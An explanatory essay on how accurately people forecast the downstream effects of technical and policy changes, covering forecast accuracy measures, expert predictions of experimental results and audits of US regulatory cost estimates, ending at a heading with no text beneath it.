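# How well humans forecast the downstream effects of technical changes

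## What does it mean to forecast an effect, and how is accuracy measured?

The downstream effects of a change to a policy, a piece of software or a technology are its consequences beyond the thing directly altered. For example, a program that relied on the old version may stop working, people may behave differently, or a cost may turn up in someone else's budget. An impact assessment states what a change will do, to what, and by how much. Economists, regulators, programmers and product teams all make such forecasts, and for many of them we now have a record of what happened afterwards. AI systems have begun to write impact assessments too. People often grade those assessments, so the record of human forecasting helps us judge how far to trust the grades.

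Default settings are a good first case because a company can change one in minutes and affect every user who never opens the settings. On 4 March 2026, the AI company Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" in Claude Code, its program for writing software, from high to medium. This setting controls how long the AI model works on a problem before answering. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program looked frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the model had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort in internal tests, with much shorter waits on most tasks.

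One can easily list more possible effects of such a change. Users' paid allowances might last longer. Some people might turn the effort back up, while others might never notice the setting. The AI's code might contain more mistakes, which might surface weeks later in programs whose owners have never used Claude Code. Human reviewers might need more time, and customers might leave. In practice, users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

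### What differs because of the change

To forecast an effect is to predict what a change will cause, for example that a new default will cause 500 extra complaints in March. A plain forecast that complaints will rise in March can be checked by counting them, but a count cannot show how many the new default caused, because some would have arrived anyway. Anthropic had similar difficulty interpreting complaints about Claude Code. On 26 March it released a second change, which had a bug that made the program repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. This problem and an earlier one overlapped for twelve days. Different users met different faults on different dates, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback.

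The count leaves out the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the change. The effect of a change, which researchers also call its treatment effect, is the difference between the outcome with the change and the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes this for a single person or object u as Y(u, t) − Y(u, c), where Y is the outcome, t the treatment and c the alternative, or control. An effect is therefore always relative to some alternative. For example, medium effort might look harmful compared with high effort but helpful compared with low effort.

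Only one of the two outcomes, with the change or without it, ever happens. In Holland's example, a child spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and takes a test at the end. Nobody can see the score that the same child would have earned that year on the standard programme. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and describes two ways around it, each of which rests on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

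One way, common in engineering, is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between trials, so that an earlier or later trial can stand in for the missing outcome. For example, version 7.0 of the Linux operating system changed the default for when the system may interrupt a running program. In April 2026, *sched*, a message from Dipietro to the Linux developers, reported a test of the database PostgreSQL on one large server. The database handled 50,752 transactions a second with the new default, averaged over three runs, and 98,566 with the new default removed and everything else unchanged. The new default therefore cut throughput by nearly half on that machine and workload.

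The comparison is clean, but it covers only one setup. Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, repeated the test on a smaller machine with another type of processor and at first saw no such drop. Further discussion pointed to how the server managed its memory. The news site LWN reported in *The 7.0 scheduler regression that wasn't* that the problem was less serious than the first report suggested, though some workloads were very sensitive to memory settings. A forecast of an effect has to specify the hardware, settings and workload it applies to, because two careful people can correctly measure different results on different setups.

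The other way around Holland's problem is to estimate the average effect of a change instead of its effect on each individual. If some people get the change and others do not, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates this effect, provided the groups are alike in other respects. Suppose Anthropic had compared the users who stayed on medium effort with those who switched back to high. People with harder problems were probably quicker to switch, so the comparison would have mixed up the effect of the setting with the difficulty of the work. Randomly assigning the setting would have made the groups alike, apart from chance differences. Software companies do this in A/B tests, where they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the outcomes. This still gives only an average, and an average effect of zero could mean that half the users gained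 and the other half lost as much.

### Direction, size, coverage and confidence

A forecast can prove right in some respects and wrong in others once the result is known.

The loosest test is whether a forecast gets the direction of the effect right. *Building an Atlas of Social Experiments* (2026) counts the share of experiments in which the predicted effect has the same sign as the reported one. Random guessing would score about half, but that is often too low a baseline, because where most tested changes help, a forecaster who always answers "it will help" will look skilled. For example, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked AI models to forecast the results of economics studies before the models could have seen them, and relatively few of the results turned out to be harmful.

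Forecasting the size of an effect is a harder test. The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the result. A plain average of the errors shows bias, the tendency to guess too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions cancel. In a set of ten temperature forecasts that weather scientists use for teaching, the plain average is 0.8 °C, while the mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, is 2.8 °C. The mean squared error, which averages the squares of the errors, gives large misses extra weight.

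To compare effects on test scores with effects on income, researchers usually divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies from person to person. Most effects on this scale are well below 1, so forecast errors look tiny and need a benchmark, such as the error from forecasting zero for every effect. For studies released since May 2026, the newest AI model that Vivalt tested had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for the zero forecast. The model roughly halved the error, which is a real achievement but less impressive than 0.021 looks by itself.

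When a forecast is a list of effects, it matters how many of the real effects the list includes. Suppose a change to a large program affects 60 of its components, and an engineer names 20 components, of which 18 really are affected. Precision, the share of predicted effects that are real, is 18 of 20, or 90%. Recall, the share of real effects that the engineer predicted, is 18 of 60, or 30%. Someone who checks only the listed components will think the forecast is excellent, because the 42 missing ones go unnoticed until something breaks.

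The overall share of correct answers is a poor substitute for these two figures. If the program has 600 components, an engineer who lists none as affected is right about the 540 unaffected ones and scores 90%, while the engineer with the list of 20 scores just under 93%. The same distortion occurs in forecasts of rare weather, where "no event" is nearly always the correct answer, according to a guide to checking weather forecasts from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre.

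Raising either precision or recall usually lowers the other. Naming all 600 components would bring recall to 100% but precision down to 10%. Which to favour depends on which kind of mistake does more harm. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where a missed fog is so expensive that forecasters may be justified in predicting it too often. Etezadi, Darif and colleagues (2026), in *DRILS*, make a similar argument about their AI system, which lists the written requirements of a car's software that a proposed change would affect. They emphasise recall because an analyst can strike a false alarm off the list, but they also want precision because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Software researchers often combine precision and recall in the F1 score, which is low if either of them is low. The engineer with 90% precision and 30% recall gets an F1 of 45%.

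The remaining test is calibration, which applies when a forecaster attaches a probability, such as an 80% chance that an update will break something. A single event cannot show whether 80% was right, so calibration is checked over many forecasts by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% happen. Forecasts of an effect's size can be checked in the same way. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result four times in five, and then checked how often they did.

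The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens (a gap of 0.2) and 0.64 if it does not (a gap of 0.8). Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squares for both "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. The form now common gives half the original figure and runs from 0 to 1.

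Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting a probability they did not believe. Suppose a type of event happens 80% of the time. A forecaster who always says 0.8 gets an average penalty of 0.16, from 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 1 gets no penalty when the event happens and a penalty of 1 when it doesn't, for a worse average of 0.20.

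Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who gave 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. On the modern Brier scale, where 0 is perfect, that forecaster scores 0.21, while the actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones, score about 0.10. When an event is rare, even a constant forecast can score close to 0. If 2% of software updates cause an outage, forecasting 0.02 for every update gets a Brier score of about 0.02 without identifying any of the dangerous ones.

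### Ranking effects and sizing them

Many studies of forecasting report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely forecasts and results rise and fall together. A high correlation does not mean that the forecasts were close to the results. Suppose a team forecasts gains of 10, 20 and 30 from three changes, and the actual gains are 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is exactly 1 because the forecasts have the right order and proportions, but each is too large by a factor of about 3.3, and the average miss is 14. Forecasting no gain from any of the changes would have reduced the average miss to 6, but would not have shown which change was best.

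The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists under the World Meteorological Organization, warns that forecasts with large errors can still correlate well with results, because correlation ignores bias. Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the effects, discards even more information about their size.

Whether a team needs an accurate ranking or accurate sizes depends on the decision. A team with time for only one of the three changes needs just the ranking, and these forecasts would lead it to the right choice. If a change has to gain more than 12 units to be worth making, the team needs to know the sizes. The forecasts would justify the second and third changes, but both would actually gain less than 12 units.

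In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied forecasts of research results on a public prediction website, with results available for 66 projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good predictor of the actual effect.

The slope of a line fitted through a plot of results against forecasts captures part of the difference. In the invented example, the slope is 0.3 because every extra 10 units of forecast gain came with 3 extra units of real gain. A slope of 1 would mean that differences between forecasts matched differences between results. The slopes for the three newest AI models in Vivalt's study were between 0.86 and 0.90, so the models exaggerated those differences somewhat. A consistent exaggeration is among the easier errors to correct if there is a record of past forecasts from which to estimate it.

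### Ground truth

To calculate any of these scores, researchers compare the answers of a forecaster or an AI system with a set of reference answers called the ground truth. Despite the name, the reference answers may be wrong.

Forecasts are sometimes scored against measurements that contain errors of their own. An experiment on a few hundred people only estimates an effect, and a different few hundred would give a slightly different estimate, so even a perfect forecast of the true effect would appear to be wrong. CAWCR notes that weather scientists mostly ignore errors in their observations, which they can do when those errors are much smaller than the forecast errors. In social experiments, the measurement errors are often not that small. When Vivalt subtracted the error due to the experiments' sampling noise, for the studies that reported enough detail, the newest model's mean squared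 error fell from 0.021 to 0.015.

In other cases, forecasts are scored against human judgements. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) tested an AI system that predicts which other parts of a program will need changing after a programmer fixes a bug. Three evaluators with several years' experience of the programming language labelled each piece of changed code in past bug fixes as part of the fix itself, a consequence of the fix ("impacted"), or unrelated. All three labelled the same 100 sets of changes, after agreeing on guidelines in a practice round.

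The evaluators' lists of impacted code overlapped by 51% on average. Overlap is the number of items both people marked divided by the number at least one of them marked, so two people who each list 15 items and share 10 overlap by 50%. The evaluators settled these cases by majority vote and discussion, and then each labelled a further 100 sets alone, so the ground truth for most of the finished dataset is one person's reading of the code. The best version of the AI system reached a precision of 37.8% and a recall of 38.0% against these labels. Some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, but it is impossible to tell how many from these two percentages.

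## How well do experts predict the results of policy and behavioural experiments?

Randomised experiments have a comparison group, which most changes lack, so their results are about the best ground truth available for testing forecasts of effects. Researchers describe an experiment to other people before its results come out, usually in a short online survey, and ask them to predict each result. They have to ask beforehand because people who have already seen a result tend to think they expected it.

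Some surveys ask for the outcome in each group, and others ask for the difference between groups. A forecaster can do well on one and badly on the other. In 2019, Cohn and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* on an experiment in which they gave "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and recorded how many people tried to return them. Some wallets held no money, some held $13 and some held $94. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, compare the return rates with economists' predictions:

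| | No money | $13 | $94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Actual return rate | 39% | 57% | 66% |

The economists predicted the return rate for wallets containing $94 exactly, but they expected the money to lower the rate by 3 percentage points, and it raised the rate by 27.

### Fifteen treatments and 208 academics

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) tested how well academics could predict how different incentives affect effort. Nearly 10,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, did a simple task and received a score for how much work they put in. The instructions came in 18 versions, which differed by about one paragraph. Some versions offered money for each unit of work, while others relied on motives such as comparison with other workers. About 550 people saw each version, enough to measure its average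 score precisely.

DellaVigna and Pope then contacted 314 economists and psychologists found through conferences on behavioural research. They showed the experts the average scores for three versions with different rates of pay and asked them to predict the averages for the other 15. Of those contacted, 208 completed all the forecasts.

The average of these forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, which is strong but based on only 15 treatments. If the treatments were a random sample of all those one might test, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.43 to 0.92.

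The average forecast also missed the actual score by an average of only 5%. But the treatment effects were differences between scores, which are much smaller than the scores themselves. If a message raises the average score from 2,000 to 2,100, a forecast of 2,000 is within 5% of the score but misses the whole effect. The academics also had information that forecasters of a new policy rarely get, because they could tell from the three results they saw roughly how high scores ran and how strongly people responded to pay.

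Individual academics missed by an average of 8% of the score, and the group's average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them. For several treatments, most of the academics were closer to the result than the average forecast was, but few managed this consistently across all 15. A government department or company usually consults one or two experts, so the 8% figure is a better guide to the accuracy it can expect.

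DellaVigna and Pope tested several ways to identify the more accurate experts, and none worked. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and academics with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer. People who had published on the topic of a treatment did not predict its results any better. Neither a forecaster's field nor experience with Mechanical Turk made a difference, and PhD students were at least as accurate as the academics. The academics had expected highly cited researchers to do better and PhD students to do worse.

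These comparisons are mostly among people who already know the subject well, so they are not evidence that training in economics or psychology is useless. To test whether such training helps, DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from undergraduates, business students and Mechanical Turk workers. All three groups predicted the scores less accurately than the academics, and the Mechanical Turk workers were by far the least accurate.

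When DellaVigna and Pope looked only at the order of the treatments, the academics' advantage disappeared. In every group, the typical person's ranking had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the true one. The online workers' average forecast reached 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics. Many online workers had misjudged how hard people work at this task in general, which made all 15 of their forecasts too high or all 15 too low but didn't affect the order. A company looking for the most motivating message could have asked online workers, but it would have needed the academics to estimate how much extra work to expect.

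Forecasters' accuracy on one treatment was a better guide to their accuracy on the others than their rank or reputation. Among the non-experts, people whose forecast for one payment treatment was 100 points closer to the result were on average 30 points closer on the rest. Among the academics the difference was only 9 points, perhaps because they differed less from one another.

### A hundred projects

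A ten-thousand-person experiment on a single website shows little about how well experts predict the effects of school programmes or tax reforms. DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, set up the Social Science Prediction Platform to collect forecasts for a wider range of studies. Researchers post a description of their study, and volunteers and a paid panel predict the results, typically in five to twenty minutes. Recent surveys have covered exempting food from sales tax in Papua New Guinea, a mental health app in Mexico and unpaid leave at the travel company Trip.com.

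DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed the first 100 projects, which had attracted 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. About 34,000 of these forecasts were for the 66 projects with known results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, although their average forecast was informative. Expertise again helped little. Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but people with expertise in a study's field were no more accurate than those without it. The paid panel did better than most users. Practice alone does not seem to explain this, because people outside the panel who made many forecasts were not generally more accurate.

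Unexpectedly, more confident forecasters were less accurate. In the experiment with 15 treatments, by contrast, confidence had been some guide to accuracy among PhD students, business students and online workers. In posts about the paper, Vivalt (2025) attributes this negative correlation to a set of overconfident forecasters. The platform follows the same people from study to study, but someone who sees only one forecast from each person cannot tell whether a confident answer comes from one of these overconfident forecasters.

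The best available figures for the size of the overestimate come from Evans, Imai and Toussaert's broader collection of 104 papers in which people predicted the results of social science studies. The papers cover more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. In an early version of *Predicting Social Science Results*, which they describe as very preliminary, forecasts of treatment effects were 0.10 SD too high on average, and the median overestimate was 0.12 SD. This is a large error for the kinds of programme that researchers usually test. If a programme raises test scores by 0.10 SD, a forecast that is 0.10 SD too high is double the true effect.

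The correlation between average forecasts and results was 0.28 in this collection, far below the 0.77 for the 15 treatments. Much of the gap probably reflects how different the two tasks are. DellaVigna and Pope's academics compared versions of one job on one scale, and were shown three results. Forecasters across the 104 papers had to predict effects as different as that of a cash grant on income in one country and that of a letter on voting in another, with no common reference point. Many of the experiments were also smaller, which makes their results noisier and lowers the correlation however good the forecasts are.

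The two collections are not independent, since 24 of the 104 papers recruited forecasters through the Social Science Prediction Platform. Both could also make forecasters look more optimistic than they are. Evans and colleagues found that a large fraction of researchers collected forecasts only after seeing their own results, and they suspect that some of these researchers had found no effect and wanted to show that this was surprising. A collection built this way contains too many failed programmes, so a sensible forecast for a typical programme will look too high.

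The opposite bias is also possible, because 34 of the platform's first 100 projects had no results when DellaVigna and Vivalt wrote their paper. If studies that find no effect take longer to appear, including the missing results would make the overestimate larger.

The way a survey asks for forecasts can also change them. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) randomly varied how they asked people to predict the results of three development studies. Most variations made little difference, including whether people typed a number or moved a slider, but people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range. Part of any measured overestimate may therefore come from the range of answers offered.

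### Experts against the guess of "no effect"

Experts can overestimate effects so much that predicting no effect would be more accurate. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, pooled five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists had predicted experimental results, and compared their predictions with random guesses, simple statistical models and rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect". The scientists were never consistently better than the simple models and rules, and they were often worse. They overestimated both how well interventions work and how often published psychology findings replicate.

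This is consistent with the 0.77 correlation, because forecasts can correlate well with results and still be much too large. Behavioural scientists seem to know something about which treatments work better, but they overestimate the effects of all of them. The zero forecast can still be beaten, as the language models in Vivalt's study of economics experiments did comfortably.

A political programme in Pakistan shows in more detail how experts come to make forecasts that are too high. Members of the provincial assembly of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa recorded messages for automated phone calls to households in their districts. Some calls included a question that people could answer by pressing a key. Later, some households received a call describing what their representative had done in response, while others received a general thank-you. The programme had no detectable effect on what people thought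 of their representative or the government, or on whether they would hold politicians to account.

In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues asked 280 people who did not yet know the trial's results to predict them. Most were political scientists at universities, from graduate students to professors, and some worked at a Pakistani research institute that runs such experiments. Their average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects.

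A ratio like this exaggerates the error when the true effect is close to zero. For example, a prediction of 0.10 SD is five times a true effect of 0.02 SD but misses it by only 0.08 SD. The ratio does reflect that people expected a useful programme and got one that did almost nothing. They had reason to consider that possibility, since about half of published randomised experiments in economics report no statistically significant effect, as do between about a third and nearly half of those in three leading political science journals.

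The forecasters also mispredicted the steps by which the programme was supposed to work. A phone message can only change the minds of people who pick up, so Ahrenshop and colleagues asked what share of households would pick up and what share of those would then answer the question. The average forecast for each was just over 50%, which was about 25 percentage points too low for picking up and about 25 points too high for answering the question.

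Ahrenshop and colleagues expected people to predict smaller effects if they thought about these response rates first. They randomly varied the order of the questions, but the order made no difference. People apparently judged the programme's effect as a whole, without working it out from how many households would take part.

An earlier pilot with 1,200 households had also found no effect. Some forecasters learned this before they predicted the response rates, and others only afterwards. Among forecasters who said they were unfamiliar with research on technology in government, those who knew about the pilot predicted response rates 16 percentage points lower than those who didn't. Among those who said they were familiar with that research, the difference was 0.4 points.

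Forecasters who knew about the pilot were also too optimistic about the programme's effects. *How Do Policymakers Update*, a study of how officials learn from research, points out that pilots run by charities often show larger effects than the full programmes that follow, so the forecasters should have given the pilot more weight.

The people who learned about the pilot before predicting response rates had also predicted the programme's effects first, unlike the others, so either the news or the order of the questions could have lowered their forecasts. The order seems less likely to matter only to people unfamiliar with the research, so the experts' failure to revise is probably real, but it comes from one programme and one group of forecasters.

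### Picking the better of two policies

Officials who can try only one of two policies mainly need to know which is better. Evans and colleagues checked how often forecasts favoured the better one, using pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome. They combined the forecasts in six ways, including the average, the most optimistic forecast and a vote in which each forecaster backs one policy. Some of these methods beat random guessing, which is a modest success because guessing picks the better policy half the time.

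The ranking results from DellaVigna and Pope suggest how well forecasters can do under good conditions. Individual forecasters, whether professors or online workers, achieved a rank correlation of about 0.4. If forecasts and results both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, that means picking the better of two treatments about 64% of the time. Averaging the academics' forecasts raised the correlation to 0.83, which corresponds to choosing correctly about 82% of the time, and averaging the online workers' forecasts raised it to 0.95, or about 90%. These percentages apply to versions of one simple task with a clear score. For more varied policies, the success rate could well be closer to that of a single forecaster.

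The early analysis by Evans and colleagues found a similar mixture of skill and optimism in yes-or-no forecasts. Forecasters gave a probability of at least 50% to three quarters of the events that happened and to 43% of those that did not. They gave published findings an average 55% chance of holding up in a repeat study, but only 42% did. Their forecasts were still moderately correlated with the outcomes, so a funder with money for a few repeat studies could use them to decide which findings to check first.

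### Trends are a different problem

The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, tested social scientists' forecasts of trends rather than experimental results, though it is often cited as evidence that social scientists cannot predict. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues gave teams of social scientists past data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and asked them to predict how each would change, month by month, over the next year. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Six months later, with new data available, 120 teams made 546.

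On average, the scientists forecast no more accurately than simple statistical models, such as extending a straight line through the past data or assuming that the latest value will persist. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

Nobody in these tournaments had to estimate the effect of a particular change, so the poor result is weak evidence about how well the same people would predict a policy's effect.

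The tournaments complicate the finding that expertise does not help. Scientists with expertise in the subject they were forecasting were more accurate, as were those who used simpler models and based their forecasts on earlier data. Subject experts may have done better because they knew how a measure had behaved in the past, which is most of the evidence available for forecasting a trend. Experts on a new kind of policy have less past evidence to use.

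### What forecasters of experiments are not asked

In all of the experiments, the researchers chose the outcomes and gave forecasters a list of them. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, authors mark several key questions, often the ones they consider most important. The first 100 projects had 1,482 key questions. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, used the same procedure when they asked people to predict the findings of their own paper.

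Forecasters in these studies predict effects that someone else has already thought of, which is much easier than writing an impact assessment. The political scientists only had to say how far robocalls would change three sets of opinions. They did not have to think of the opinions, or ask whether the calls would annoy people or take up the time of the politicians' staff. The studies measure how well people predict the direction, size and order of the listed effects, but not recall, because nobody counts the real effects that were missing from the list.

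The results also tend to arrive quickly. DellaVigna and Pope's workers finished their task in one sitting, and even a long pilot, such as Trip.com's unpaid leave, lasts a year. Forecasting studies rarely cover effects that take a decade to appear, because the forecasts couldn't be scored until then. Otis's report on a forecasting workshop describes an exception, in which Kate Casey and colleagues collected predictions of the long-run effects of a community development programme in Sierra Leone. The forecasters included local policymakers and students as well as academics in richer countries.

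Researchers also choose which changes to test, and they have little reason to run an experiment whose result everyone can guess, such as a trial of whether fewer people buy a product when its price doubles. The record therefore leaves out many easy forecasts, and people may well predict everyday changes better than they predict the results of experiments. But researchers mostly test programmes that they expect to help, so the record contains little about changes people make to save money or meet a deadline, where harm is more likely.

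## How accurate are official estimates of what a rule or public project will do?

Unlike forecasters of experiments, officials who propose a rule have to identify its effects themselves. They estimate which firms the rule will reach, how those firms will respond, and what that response will cost and achieve. Since 1981, US agencies have had to publish such an analysis for every major rule, usually one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. Planners make similar estimates for railways, bridges and roads. People who audit these estimates mostly report the direction and rough size of the error.

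### Checking an estimate afterwards

An audit compares the agency's estimate from before the change took effect (ex ante) with an estimate based on what happened afterward (ex post). The ex post figure is still an estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without the change.

Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, describes how auditors fill that gap. In one case, the economist Randall Lutter studied a rule that made egg farmers control a type of salmonella found almost exclusively in eggs. He compared illnesses from this type with illnesses from other types, which are common in poultry but not in eggs. If the rule worked, illnesses from the egg type should have fallen relative to the others. Lutter could not rule out that the rule had no effect.

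When there is no such comparison group, auditors may use an economic model, the price of tradable pollution permits, or the agency's own assumptions about what would have happened without the rule. The last option is the weakest, because auditors then attribute to the rule every change the agency failed to foresee, including changes the rule did not cause.

An auditor also has to decide which figure to check. Suppose an agency predicts that a rule will cut pollution by 100,000 tons at $500 a ton, for a total of $50 million. Firms then cut only 70,000 tons, at $500 a ton, and spend $35 million. The agency overstated the total cost by 43%, even though its estimate of the cost per ton was correct. If each ton does the same harm, it also overstated the total benefit by 43%, and the ratio of benefits to costs was as predicted.

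Errors can also cancel out. If those 70,000 tons had cost $714 per ton, firms would have spent the predicted $50 million, and an auditor who looked only at the total would have found no error.

Few estimates are ever checked against what actually happened. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, point out that agencies have no legal duty to audit themselves and little incentive to, since the results may embarrass them. Firms often keep their costs confidential. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts, some of whom were sure that detailed evidence existed for particular rules, but in several cases it could not be found. Their final sample had 25 rules. A 2019 law makes US agencies plan how they will evaluate their programmes, but according to Resources for the Future's *Looking Back to Assess How Well Environmental Regulations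 Work*, it does not require them to audit their regulations.

### Regulators' cost estimates

Simpson (2011) examined ten surveys of such audits in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* In all ten, the early estimates were too high more often than too low. The table gives the counts from three of these surveys and from Morgenstern's later review. In the three surveys, an estimate counts as about right if it came within 25% of the later figure. Morgenstern's review uses the same threshold more loosely.

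| Review | Cost too high | About right | Cost too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues (25 rules, 6 of them unclear) | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| US Office of Management and Budget, 2005 (40 rules) | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, UK, 2006 (8 rules) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Morgenstern (12 comparisons) | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The rows overlap because the Office of Management and Budget took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. The 1999 paper reports six underestimates of total cost in its abstract but two in its table and discussion. In the version published in 2000, agencies overestimated total cost for 14 of the 28 rules and underestimated it for 3.

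Harrington and colleagues found that much of the error in total cost came from misjudging how much pollution a rule would cut, as in the invented example. The two main US agencies in their sample were the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA. The agencies' estimates of cost per unit were too high for six rules, too low for six and about right for seven, but they often expected larger reductions in pollution than they got. Steelmakers, for instance, spent far less than OSHA had predicted on making coke ovens safer, mainly because many did not fully comply. That rule therefore does not prove that regulation is cheaper than officials fear.

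In other cases people found a cheaper way to comply. When US officials considered a strict limit on a pesticide residue in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers changed their practices after the limit took effect and had to destroy only three cows.

### Usually too high, but biased?

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that counting how often official cost estimates were too high does not justify marking down every estimate. Suppose that nine rules in ten cost $80 million and the tenth costs $280 million, and nobody can tell in advance which is which. An agency that predicts $100 million for every rule is right on average, even though its estimate is too high for nine rules in ten.

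Some surveys average the ratio of predicted to actual cost instead, which has a similar flaw. In Simpson's example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the agency correctly predicts the average, 100. The ratio is 2 if the rule costs 50 and 0.67 if it costs 150. These average 1.33, so the agency appears to overestimate costs by 33% even though its prediction was unbiased.

Simpson then tried a fairer test. For the 18 rules with usable figures, he fitted a line relating the later estimates to the original ones. The slope was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.08. This is consistent with either no overall bias or a moderate one, because 18 rules are too few to tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.8. Eight of the rules came from one set of Dutch estimates that was unusually accurate for the field.

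The individual errors are more striking than the average, with original estimates ranging from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times as much. Even if someone could estimate the average bias well, correcting for it would do little to help an official who needs to know the cost of one particular rule.

Morgenstern's 2018 review covers 34 comparisons of estimates with outcomes, 12 for costs and 22 for benefits or effectiveness, and finds that the estimates tended to overstate both slightly. The ten overestimates among the 12 cost comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because five come from one study of efficiency standards for household appliances and four are for a single loan programme for sewage works, counted separately in four states. The appliance study also used the agency's own baseline, so it attributed all unforeseen technical progress to the standards.

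One of the two underestimates was for the EPA's renewable fuel standard, which required fuel companies to blend biofuels into petrol and diesel. The price of the credits that companies used to comply, which is an upper bound on the cost, exceeded the agency's estimate by as much as 1,400% in 2013. Speculation probably explains part of the gap, but costs based on the typical credit price were still well above the estimate. Simpson had warned that rare, very large underestimates like this one could offset many small overestimates.

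For benefits, Morgenstern counts 10 overestimates, 6 underestimates and 6 estimates that were about right. In some of the overestimates, almost none of the predicted benefit appeared. Fraas and Egorenkov (2018), in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, studied five of the most expensive early EPA rules on toxic air pollution. They found important reductions in emissions from printing and publishing and from pulp and paper, but in oil refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture they found little or no reduction that they could attribute to the rules.

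### Predicting what firms will do

The estimated cost of a rule depends on a prediction of how firms will comply. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, checked these predictions using 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules. For 10 of the 13, firms complied differently from how the agency had expected.

The EPA, for example, expected most car plants to comply with a rule on factory fumes by installing treatment equipment, even though it knew that changing the paint would be cheaper. Manufacturers mostly changed the paint. Some had begun to do so before the rule came out. Companies also negotiated with their paint suppliers for all their plants at once, while the agency had modelled each plant separately.

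An estimate of total cost can be right even when the prediction about behaviour is wrong. Fraas and colleagues could assess the EPA's estimates of total cost for only three of the 13 rules. Two were probably too high, and the third was about right for the first years of the programme. Of the estimates of cost per unit, four were probably too high and at least two too low, though the evidence often came from only some of the firms. Fraas and colleagues decline to say whether the EPA's estimates are generally too high or too low, which seems right given so few rules.

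### Which rules get audited

Auditors do not choose rules at random. Eleven of the 28 studies concern a single programme, which let power plants trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. It is easy to study because plants must report detailed data and permit prices are public. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 review used permits, charges or similar incentives, although such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Agencies overestimated the cost of seven of those eight, so including so many of them raises the overall share of overestimates. Harrington and colleagues concede that economists, who do most of the audits, are especially interested in this type of rule because they see it as their profession's idea.

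Many of the auditors also have ties to the agencies. The EPA partly funded the 1999 review, and Morgenstern was then on leave from a senior post there. Simpson, Kopits and Wolverton worked for the EPA when they wrote their papers. These ties give them access and knowledge that outsiders lack, and their findings are not flattering to the agency. But more audits by people with no connection to it would be useful.

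Auditors disagree about whether costs were overestimated even for the sulphur dioxide programme, the most heavily studied of all. The 1999 review classed its costs as overestimated. Morgenstern classes the costs of its second phase as underestimated, because many plants did not choose the cheapest way to comply. Fraas and colleagues judge that the EPA's estimate of the total cost was about right for the first years, but that its estimate of the cost per ton was probably too high in both phases. The answer depends on which years, type of cost and version of the official estimate the auditor picks.

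### Costs and harms that nobody listed

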